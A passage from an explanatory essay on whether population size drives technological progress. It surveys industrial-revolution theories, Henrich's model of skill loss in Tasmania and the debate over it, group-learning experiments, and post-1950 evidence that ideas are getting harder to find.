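Joel Mokyr puts more weight on culture. He argues that a small elite of European scientists, engineers and skilled craftsmen came to believe that people could improve their lives by gathering and sharing useful knowledge. This competes more directly with the population explanation, because if a small elite made the decisive inventions, a million more farmers would add little unless some of their children could join that elite. But its members read each other's work across Europe, and printing had made books far cheaper. So Mokyr's account is partly about how many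 people could learn from each other, which also matters in Kremer's theory. The timing in Mokyr's account is hard to test because a change in beliefs has no clear starting date.

### Coal, colonies and high wages

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had conveniently located coal and because its American trade supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have required large areas of land at home.

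Coal supplied 84 petajoules of energy in England and Wales in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, according to estimates by the historian Tony Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Energy from all other sources combined, including people, animals and firewood, rose only from 85 to 146 petajoules. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land.

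Coal and colonies are an alternative to population as an explanation of why British incomes rose. In Kremer's equations, they act like an increase in land, which allows more people to live at the same income even if nobody invents anything. But coal could replace so much land only because people had invented steam engines and ways of smelting iron with coke, so invention still needs explaining.

Robert Allen's explanation is the one most opposed to Kremer's. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. The spinning jenny was worth developing in Britain but not in countries where spinners earned little. On this view, a large population can slow invention by keeping wages low, which would make China's size a disadvantage. This effect would outweigh the larger number of inventors in Kremer's model only if the incentive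 to invent rose faster than the cube of income. That condition is hard to meet if the incentive rises smoothly with wages, but easier if a machine becomes profitable only above a certain wage.

Allen's theory also relies on growth during the seventeenth century to explain why British wages were high in the eighteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore think the theory helps explain how growth continued and what kinds of machines people invented, but not how growth began.

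### Chance

Britain may also have been lucky. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses a formula that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised for the evolution of intelligent life. If an event requires k unlikely steps, the probability that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t^k, as long as that probability is small. Naudé counts at least six steps towards industrialization, including a large population, enough knowledge and a shift towards smaller, better educated families. He bases the number six on his reading of other explanations, and one industrial revolution is not enough evidence to test it.

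In Carter's formula, each step has a fixed chance per year regardless of population. If each person instead had some chance of completing a step, steps would become more likely as population grew, and an explanation based on chance would be compatible with Kremer's theory. With equal chances per person, China in the mid-seventeenth century would have been about 26 times as likely as England to take the next step. That comparison makes England's lead look stranger than it was, because many other places were equally small and any of them could have been first. If European inventors were learning from each other, it is fairer to compare China with Europe as a whole.

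## Toolkits of small societies and laboratory groups

Nobody can count the people whose ideas reached a British inventor in 1700. Anthropologists have therefore studied the effect of population size on technology in societies of a few thousand people, whose toolkits are small enough to list in full, and psychologists have studied it in groups of volunteers. Much of this research is about how people keep the knowledge they already have, which Kremer treats only briefly. Skills can be lost because each generation has to learn them from the one before, and learners make mistakes.

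### Copying the most skilled person

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled how copying mistakes add up in groups of different sizes. Each of N people has some level of skill at a craft, such as making nets. In the next generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short because the craft is hard to learn by watching, but a few surpass that person through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

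When people copy a craft, the typical learner falls short by an amount a, and b measures how widely the learners' results spread. Simple crafts have a small a, and crafts that people misunderstand in many different ways have a large b.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. If the curve peaks at skill level m, then on average

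- a member of the group has skill m + 0.577b
- the best of N people has skill m + b(0.577 + ln N)
- a copy of the best person has that person's skill, minus a, plus 0.577b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The loss a is the same in every group. The gain from choosing the best person rises with N, because the best of a thousand net makers is usually better than the best of ten. A wide spread of attempts also helps, because one of them is more likely to be an improvement.

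Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and N* is about 620. The craft gets worse from one generation to the next if there are fewer learners than this, and improves if there are more. The next table shows what happens to four crafts of different difficulty when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, with changes in skill given in units of b.

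| a/b | Critical number of learners | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 620 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,600 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

A shrinking group can therefore lose a difficult craft while still improving easier ones. Someone may reinvent the lost craft, but it will deteriorate again unless there are enough learners. In Henrich's account, the decline stops when people settle for a simpler tool that they can copy well enough.

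Population size N enters Henrich's equation as a logarithm, so it matters much more in small groups than in large ones. When a/b is 7, going from 800 to 1,600 learners more than triples the rate of improvement, but going from one million to two million raises it by only 9 percent. In Kremer's simple model, doubling the population doubles the rate of progress at any size. Henrich's equation is closer to Ronald Lee's model, in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. But Henrich's equation describes a single craft, and a larger population may also practise more crafts.

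### What the Tasmanians stopped making

Henrich developed the model to explain the small toolkit of Tasmania, which ranks just above Flinders Island in Kremer's comparison of regions. By his count, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian men hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs, and had no nets, fishhooks, barbed spears or boomerangs.

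The archaeological record suggests that some of this was a loss. At Rocky Cape there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also became rarer, and they vanished from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Stone tools became somewhat finer, which the model allows for an easier craft.

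To estimate N, Henrich started from 4,000 Tasmanians, assumed that men and women learned different crafts, and left out children and old people. That leaves about 800 learners per craft, too few to maintain any craft with a/b above 7.3. Starting from 12,106 people, the highest of the newer estimates, gives about 2,400 learners and raises the limit only to 8.4. The argument therefore depends little on the exact population but heavily on a/b, which nobody has measured for a Tasmanian tool.

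Other archaeologists have proposed that Tasmanians gave up these things for good reasons. Fishing may have been a waste of time when people could hunt seals and seabirds, and grease on the skin may have kept them warmer than clothing. In reply, Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is farther south and has similar cold sea winds. Its people hunted many of the same kinds of animals, but they had bows, fishing nets, sewn capes and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. This is good evidence that a cold coast does not by itself lead people to abandon such things.

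The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians. In Henrich's equation, twice as many learners add only 0.7b per generation, so the islands' populations alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Contact with other groups is the more likely reason, since Fuegian baskets, cradles and clothing closely resembled those of people along the Chilean coast. The Tiwi, who live on two islands north of Australia, support this explanation. They numbered about 5,500 when they first met Europeans, more than Henrich's figure for Tasmania, but had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food.

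The archaeological case is weaker than the list of missing tools suggests. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Boomerangs and nets may never have reached the island. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. In Henrich's model the hardest crafts should disappear first, but people who no longer made bone points still wove baskets and built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

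Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same objects. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, but Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the later layers and fish bones do not. He also suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, the lost craft was tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from wear on the tools and practices in Australia. Without the tailoring interpretation, the best documented Tasmanian loss fits the model poorly.

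### Counting tools

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), so their result does not depend on one disputed island. They chose islands because the sea limits contact. They listed the equipment each society used to get food from the sea at about the time Europeans arrived, and counted its working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap had sixteen. Islands with fewer people had simpler equipment. Ten societies is a small sample, however, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the data from Oceania do not support Henrich's model.

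Studies of hunter-gatherers, several of them by the archaeologist Mark Collard and his co-authors, mostly found that population size had no effect on toolkits. Environmental risk was a better predictor. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have reason to make specialized and reliable equipment, however many of them there are. But when Collard's team studied some forty farming and herding peoples, those with larger populations did have more varied and complex tools.

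Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two of them, the one on Oceania and the one on farmers and herders, supported an effect of population size, and the other six did not. In four of those six, toolkits varied only with measures of environmental risk, and in a fifth they varied with both risk and how often people moved.

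They offer another explanation for the two positive results, which is that larger societies have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can spend their time practising one craft. Neither study took this into account, so the link between population size and tools may have nothing to do with choosing the best person to copy. This objection is a much bigger problem for Henrich's mechanism than for Kremer's theory, which already allows for people in larger populations raising each other's productivity by specializing.

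Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They objected mainly to how the hunter-gatherer studies measured population. The model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, but the studies used the population of each local group. One of these groups, the Panamint Shoshone of California, had five other Shoshone communities around it, and many groups in the region traded with each other and used shell money. Someone using the same method could find that large and small American cities have the same kinds of tools and conclude that population does not matter.

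The population figures were also poor. Henrich and colleagues compared the studies' figures for 15 groups in western North America with those in an older review that kept only counts based on hard evidence, and only one matched. The studies used a population of 360 for the Yokuts of the northern foothills, compared with 3,900 in the review. Errors of that size could hide a real effect. Several of the negative studies also reused much of the same data, and according to the reply, one of the six contained no test.

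These criticisms are strong enough that the hunter-gatherer studies should count for little against the theory, but they are not evidence for it. They also raise the same problem that Kremer's theory has with Eurasia. If only people who shared knowledge count, and nobody can say who they were, defenders of the theory can always blame a failed prediction on the wrong choice of population. Islands are the most useful cases because the sea largely determined who could share knowledge.

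### The Upper Palaeolithic transition

In a 2009 article in *Science*, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a version of Henrich's model to a much earlier period. They wanted to explain why complex tools, ornaments and art became common at different times in different parts of the world, a change that archaeologists call the Upper Palaeolithic transition. In their simulations, people learn first from a parent and may then learn from someone else, with skilled people more likely to attract learners. Skill accumulated more in denser populations, and more migration between groups had the same effect.

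Powell and his co-authors then used genetic data to estimate when each region became as densely populated as Europe was at its own transition. The dates agreed with the archaeological evidence in some regions but not in southern, central or northern Asia.

Vaesen and colleagues reply that newer genetic estimates give different mismatches. In those estimates, Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, during its transition, and Europe's was at a low point when its transition began. They add that the model implies more complex tools whenever a population grows, not only when it passes a certain density. Henrich and colleagues treat that density as an estimate of the density needed to keep tools of a given difficulty, which is a fair reading of the model.

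Genetic estimates of population size cannot settle the dispute. Groups that seldom intermarry preserve more genetic diversity between them, which makes estimates of their combined population too high. But groups that seldom meet also learn less from each other. An apparent rise in population can therefore result from a fall in contact, which should make tools simpler. Powell and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by relying on regions where populations had mixed, but that leaves few regions to compare.

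Their version of Henrich's model may also be fragile. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested both models under more cautious assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy. Henrich's original largely held up, but the later version did not.

### Whom people learn from

By 2016 Vaesen had become more critical of Henrich's model as well. He and his co-authors cite field studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Population size makes no difference to skill in simulations where everybody copies a parent or the majority. It matters only within a certain range when people copy somebody at random.

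Henrich had considered parents in his original paper. If learners copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes

change in average skill per generation = p × [−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

With p at 0.2, skills improve or deteriorate at a fifth of the speed, but the critical number of learners stays the same. Population stops mattering only if p is exactly zero.

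Field studies suggest that p is above zero. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most of their skills from their parents, yet young Aka men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, people learned food taboos from their parents and changed them after age 20 through contact with others. Khanty men in Siberia learn a basic ski design from their fathers and later adopt features of other people's skis that work better. Henrich and colleagues conclude that people start with their parents and turn to experts when the experts are clearly better, which fits these cases well. Still, it is unrealistic to assume that every learner can find the best person among thousands. In Kobayashi and Aoki's later version of the model, each learner can see only some of the others, and skill depends on how many people a learner sees as well as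 on the total population.

Vaesen and colleagues also question whether a decline in skill must lead to simpler tools. In their example, a group catches 100 fish a day with nets, but only 90 after a disease kills some of its members. The survivors might switch to simple fishing lines, as in Henrich's model, but they might also practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools do not fail gradually, since a bow is useless to someone who cannot make a bowstring. The effect of lost skill probably differs from tool to tool, because a badly made net still catches fish.

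The meaning of "complex" is also disputed. In Henrich's model a complex craft is one that people copy badly, but the field studies count parts, and a tool with many parts need not be hard to learn. A 2015 study by Bell, which the reply describes, measured copying more directly by estimating a and b for women in Tonga who were learning an old weaving technique. Bell found that skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

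Henrich and colleagues also complain that their critics ignored evidence from outside archaeology. Polynesian languages with more speakers gain words faster and lose them more slowly. Vocabulary depends less on climate than tools do, and a language's speakers are easier to identify than the people who share a toolkit. The result supports an effect of population size on both gain and loss, although a new word is not necessarily an improvement.

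### Experiments with groups

In an experiment, researchers set how many people each participant can learn from, so differences in climate or trade cannot explain the result. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups more often kept both skills and improved them.

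Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse for their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person alone would have an 80 percent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If everyone has that chance, at least one person still makes nets in 36 percent of pairs, 59 percent of groups of four, 83 percent of groups of eight and 97 percent of groups of sixteen. The results were close to these percentages. Eight of the pairs had given up nets by the end, as had five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen.

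So the larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more chances to do so, and there is no clear sign that their members were individually better at it. Kremer's simple model treats invention the same way.

Other experiments varied the number of people a participant could learn from. In one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), people with five demonstrators kept up their skill at editing images and tying knots better than people with one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles, and the larger groups again did better.

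Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen got a different result with paper planes in 2010. Each participant studied planes by one, two or three earlier participants and then built one. The number of earlier participants made no difference to how far the new planes flew. Henrich and colleagues think the task may have been too easy, which would fit the equation, since an easy craft needs few learners. But participants also had the same total time however many planes there were, so those with more planes had less time for each.

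Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed that handicap in a much larger experiment with 543 students. Each social group passed planes down through eight generations, and participants had the same time per plane whether they saw one, two or four. Other students worked alone, building eight planes in a row.

| Planes from the previous generation | Change in flight distance, first to eighth plane |
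|---|---|
| none (one person working alone) | +1.38 m |
| one | +1.21 m |
| two | +0.22 m |
| four | −0.23 m |

The best of four first planes usually flew farther than a single one, so the larger groups began with an advantage, but they failed to use it. Participants in every group tended to copy the planes that flew well, but they copied less accurately when they had seen more planes. Fay and colleagues suspect that the folds and flight distances of four planes were too much to remember.

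In the experiments on nets and knots, people could look up who had the best score and ignore everyone else, whereas in the one on planes they had to look at every plane. More people therefore seem to help when learners have an easy way to find the best example. Henrich assumes in his model that they do. In a village, a hunter's reputation may show learners whom to copy.

These experiments show that group size can cause people to keep or lose a skill, which no comparison of societies has shown as clearly. They provide much less evidence about invention, because the sessions are short and the researchers choose tasks they already know how to do, so nobody has to discover something unknown to everyone. The range of group sizes is also small, since going from 2 to 16 people is three doublings, while world population has doubled eleven times since 10,000 BC.

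### Contact between groups

Contact can have the same effect as a larger population. Hunters in prehistoric Texas got the bow and arrow from other peoples, after it had been spreading through North America for thousands of years. Nobody in Australia invented it in 50,000 years, although it would presumably have been useful somewhere on the continent. The Australian case also counts against Boserup's view that need drives invention, because people can need a tool and never think of it.

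Losing a craft can cut a society off from others. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that the people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific no longer made canoes fit for the open sea. Their ancestors must have arrived in such canoes, but they had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that could not leave the island group. Without seagoing canoes, they would have had fewer people to learn from, which makes further losses of skills more likely. Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to favour any particular model.

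However, groups can also do worse with more contact. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* describes a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd in which participants tried to develop a virtual remedy against a virus. They could improve a remedy step by step or combine ingredients from different ones. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work did worse than groups with only partial contact. When all members see the same early success, they tend to copy it instead of exploring alternatives that could later be combined with it. Members of partly separate groups develop different remedies, and occasional contact lets them combine them.

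People may therefore invent the most when they are split into many groups that work separately and sometimes meet. That would give Australia, with its hundreds of tribes, an advantage over Tasmania beyond its larger population. It could also have helped Europe, where inventors lived under many different rulers but read each other's books. A region's total population would then only partly predict how fast it should progress, even if everyone in it could eventually learn from everyone else.

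## Research statistics since 1950

Kremer had to use the whole population as a stand-in for the number of inventors, because nobody counted inventors in the Middle Ages. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments have collected figures on how many people work in research and how much is spent on it. Economists can use these figures to test whether more research effort brings faster progress.

The number of researchers equals the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. For small yearly changes, this means that

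growth in researchers = growth in population + growth in the research share

The next table gives the yearly growth in research employment from Jones (2023), *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, which uses statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The second period ends in 2014 for the United States and in 2015 for the others.

| Region | 1981–2002 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
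| United States | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| European Union (15 countries) | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Japan | 3.3% | 0.5% |

At these rates, the number of researchers grew about 2.5-fold in the United States over the whole period, 3.2-fold in the European countries and 2.1-fold in Japan. The American population grew by about 1 percent a year, so before 2002 roughly one third of the growth in American researchers came from population growth and two thirds from a rise in the share of people working as researchers.

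Spending shows the same trend over a longer period. Americans invested about 1 percent of national output in ideas in the 1930s and more than 6 percent in recent years, by a measure that includes research, software, music and films. The share grew by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 36 percent in another ninety years and pass 100 percent about fifty years later. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in 1963 that the share of people working in science would have to level off. Once it does, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

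### Many more researchers, but no faster growth

In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. This is the research equation with λ and φ both equal to 1, as in Kremer's simple model. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had multiplied while productivity growth had stayed level or declined. By a later estimate, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If Romer's equation were right, a growth rate of 1 percent a year would have risen to 23 percent over that period.

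Kremer knew the objection from Jones's 1992 draft and thought that φ could still be 1. He noted that growth rates had risen over the very long run, and that their stability after the war might be due to temporary causes or to problems in measuring technology. He also suggested that something other than invention, such as a scarce resource, might have become the main limit on growth. These doubts were reasonable in 1993, but a temporary cause becomes less plausible with each decade that research expands and growth does not speed up.

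Jones's remedy was to let φ be less than 1. With R for research effort, the research equation gives a growth rate of technology of

(dA/dt)/A = g × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction grows as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The rate can stay constant only if the top grows equally fast. If researchers increase at the rate n, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

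steady growth of technology = λn/(1 − φ) = n/β

where β, the difficulty exponent, is (1 − φ)/λ. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

Suppose β is 3.1, a value discussed below, and λ is 1. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.3 percent a year. If effort grows by 1 percent, technology grows by 0.3 percent. If effort stops growing when technology is advancing by 1.3 percent a year, technology continues to improve, but its growth rate falls by half in 25 years and by two thirds in 50.

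If a government permanently doubles the share of people in research, growth rises only temporarily. Technology ends up about 25 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and growth returns to its old rate. How long the boost lasts depends on β. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that growth of 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. With a low β, a temporary increase in growth can therefore last longer than the period the statistics cover.

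Better education cannot substitute forever for growth in the number of researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling give every generation the same fixed gain, so a generation with as much schooling as its parents is no more productive than they were. For researchers' skill to grow without limit, children whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

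### Chips, crops and medicines

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether constant research effort can sustain constant growth, first for the whole American economy and then for particular products. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. A laboratory that hires less able people at lower pay therefore adds less to the count than one that hires the same number of people at higher pay.

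The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues reports that research effort in the US economy as a whole rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. With productivity falling at this rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same rate of growth.

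The table gives some of their results. For the crops, the two figures come from two ways of counting the relevant research.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
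| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| New medicines | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not estimated |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The published version of 2020 lowers β for the whole economy to 3.1, and Jones rounds it to 3.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971, or growth of 35 percent a year. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold. More cautious and more generous choices of which companies to count give factors of 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel was a new company in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research that year.

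Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates for chips and corn, yet β is more than twenty times as high for corn, because β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly improvement in the product. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while density rose by 35 percent, which gives a β of 0.2. Corn yields rose by only about 1.4 percent a year, despite a large increase in research effort. Chicago Booth Review's *Economy-Boosting Ideas Are Increasingly Hard to Find* puts that increase at almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and at six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. An economy-wide β of about 3 is an average over very different fields, so it could change if research moved from one field to another.

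Bloom and colleagues counted newly approved drugs with new active ingredients. The rate of decline they found in research productivity implies that a given research effort produced about a fifth as many such drugs in 2015 as in 1970. They also compared the years of life saved by better treatment with the number of clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was less than one. Research productivity for cancer had risen for about a decade before the mid-1980s decline, however. If all cancer publications count as research, not only trials, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

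The companies also varied a great deal, and 22 percent of those observed over two decades became more productive at research. But the average decline is large in every version of the calculation, and hardly any firms show the constant research productivity that Romer's equation requires.

A β of 3.1 also fits the recent slowdown in the United States. Growth in the number of researchers fell from 3.2 to 2.1 percent a year, which by the formula should have lowered productivity growth from about 1.0 to 0.7 percent a year. Productivity growth in private business actually fell from 1.1 percent before 2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards. The agreement may be luck. Productivity growth fell much further in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. American firms also use ideas from the rest of the world, and with a β of about 3, growth should take a decade or more to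 respond fully.

### What "harder" means

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that improves technology by a given percentage. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. An objection in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concerns this definition. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling added more than 30 million times as many transistors as the first and took about 25 times as many researchers. It would be odd to conclude that researchers had become worse at improving chips.

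The knowledge exponent, φ, distinguishes the two meanings. If λ is 1, φ equals 1 − β, which is 0.8 for chips. Existing technology helps chip designers add more transistors than their predecessors could, but not enough to keep up the same percentage growth without more staff. For the economy as a whole, φ is −2.1, so even improvements of a fixed absolute size are getting harder. This claim is much stronger than the one about chips, but it relies on a much less precise measure of output.

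### Modern values in Kremer's equation

Kremer's scale exponent B, which shows whether the loop between people and ideas makes growth accelerate, equals λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ), where 1 − α is the land share. Since 1 − φ is the same as βλ, we can rewrite it as

B = λ × (1 − land share × β)

The loop therefore produces acceleration only if β is less than 1 divided by the land share. With a land share of one third, the limit is 3, just below the modern estimate of 3.1. With a land share of 0.1, the limit is 10.

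The next table compares three sets of values. In 1999, Charles Jones used the set in the middle row to simulate the history of world population.

| Source of the values | λ | φ | β | B, land share 1/3 | B, land share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Jones's simulation | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | −2.1 | 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

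If B is −0.03, each doubling of the population lowers its growth rate by about 2 percent, so growth is practically exponential and the long acceleration disappears. If B is 0.69, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 60 percent, and most of the acceleration remains. The result depends almost entirely on the land share, which nobody has measured for most of history.

The result depends on how much technology has to improve to keep incomes constant when the population grows by 1 percent. Kremer thought one third of a percent was a generous estimate, but the wages that Bouscasse and colleagues compared before and after the Black Death imply a much higher figure for medieval England, about 0.7 percent. With that figure, a β of 3.1 makes B about −1.2, and population growth would have slowed sharply as the population rose. Kremer's values would still give acceleration, with a B of about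 0.8.

Kremer's values differ so much from the modern ones largely because he derived them from two conditions. The first, taken from the population record, is that B equals 1. The second is that the steady-growth formula holds with technology growing by 2 percent a year and population growing by 1 percent in the economies that do most of the research, which requires λ/(1 − φ) to be 2. With a land share of one third, the only values that satisfy both conditions are λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5.

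For this step, Kremer treated the number of researchers as growing no faster than the population, but according to the research statistics it grew much faster. With researcher growth of 4 percent and everything else unchanged, the solution becomes λ = 3 and φ = −5. Doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the flow of ideas by eight, which is hard to believe. With β at 3.1 there is no solution, because no positive λ gives a B of 1. A single set of constants therefore cannot explain both a strongly hyperbolic past and the modern research record unless land mattered much less than Kremer assumed.

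One possible resolution is that β was lower in the past. Someone improving a plough had little to learn before reaching the limits of existing knowledge. Benjamin Jones found that inventors now are older when they first patent and work in larger teams, and he attributes both trends to the growing amount that researchers must learn. The productivity of cancer research also rose before it fell, and technology as a whole may have followed the same pattern over a longer time. Kremer, by contrast, expected systematic science to have lowered β.

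Population growth may also have accelerated less strongly than Kremer thought. Garfinkel's fit to population figures up to 1700 allowed values of B from about −0.2 to 0.5, and the modern values with a land share of one third fall inside that range. On this reading, the loop between people and ideas produced roughly exponential growth for thousands of years, and the speed-up after 1700 came from something else, such as a rising share of people looking for ideas or better incentives to look for them.

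Roodman thinks the long acceleration and falling research productivity conflict less than they seem to. If doubling all labour and capital doubles output, then doubling technology as well more than doubles it. Part of the extra output can fund more research, so in his model growth can accelerate even though each unit of research achieves less. This is mathematically correct, and the last column of the table is an example. Whether it happened depends on the land share and β, and neither is well established for the past.

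### Where recent American growth came from

According to semi-endogenous theory, all long-run growth in income per person comes from population growth. That seems to conflict with American history. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person remained steady.

Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that other changes made up the difference and cannot continue forever. He divides average growth in income per person since the 1950s, about 2 percent a year, as follows.

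| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Population growth accounts for about 15 percent of the total, and the rising research share for more than twice as much. The population figure covers only population's effect through ideas.

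Some of these numbers have better support than others. Americans averaged about four years of schooling in 1900 and thirteen by the end of the century. Each additional year raises earnings by roughly 5 to 7 percent, so it is plausible that schooling contributed half a percentage point a year to growth. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mostly because more women took jobs.

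The figure for better use of talent comes from research on falling discrimination, and Jones warns that it is very uncertain. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to its most productive plants, though errors in the data may explain most of that result.

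The split between population and the research share is mainly an assumption. Jones subtracts the other sources of growth and attributes the remaining 1 percentage point to new ideas. He assumes that technology rises by a third of a percent for each 1 percent more researchers (β = 3). The labour force grows by 1 percent a year, so population contributes a third of a point, and he assigns the other two thirds to the research share. This implies that the share grows by 2 percent a year, a rate he did not measure separately. If β were 2, population and the research share would contribute half a point each.

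An earlier version of the calculation started from measured research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, found that research effort grew by 4.2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 2.6, which supports a value near 3. But the calculation relies on the same steady-growth formula, so it cannot show that the formula is right.

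### Research spread over more products

Several economists, among them Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, answered Jones's objection with models in which a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. Suppose a country has 10 products with 100 researchers improving each one. If its population, researchers and products all double in number, each product still has 100 researchers and improves as fast as before, so the economy grows at the same rate. In these models, the total number of researchers can rise without faster growth even though research productivity never falls for any single product.

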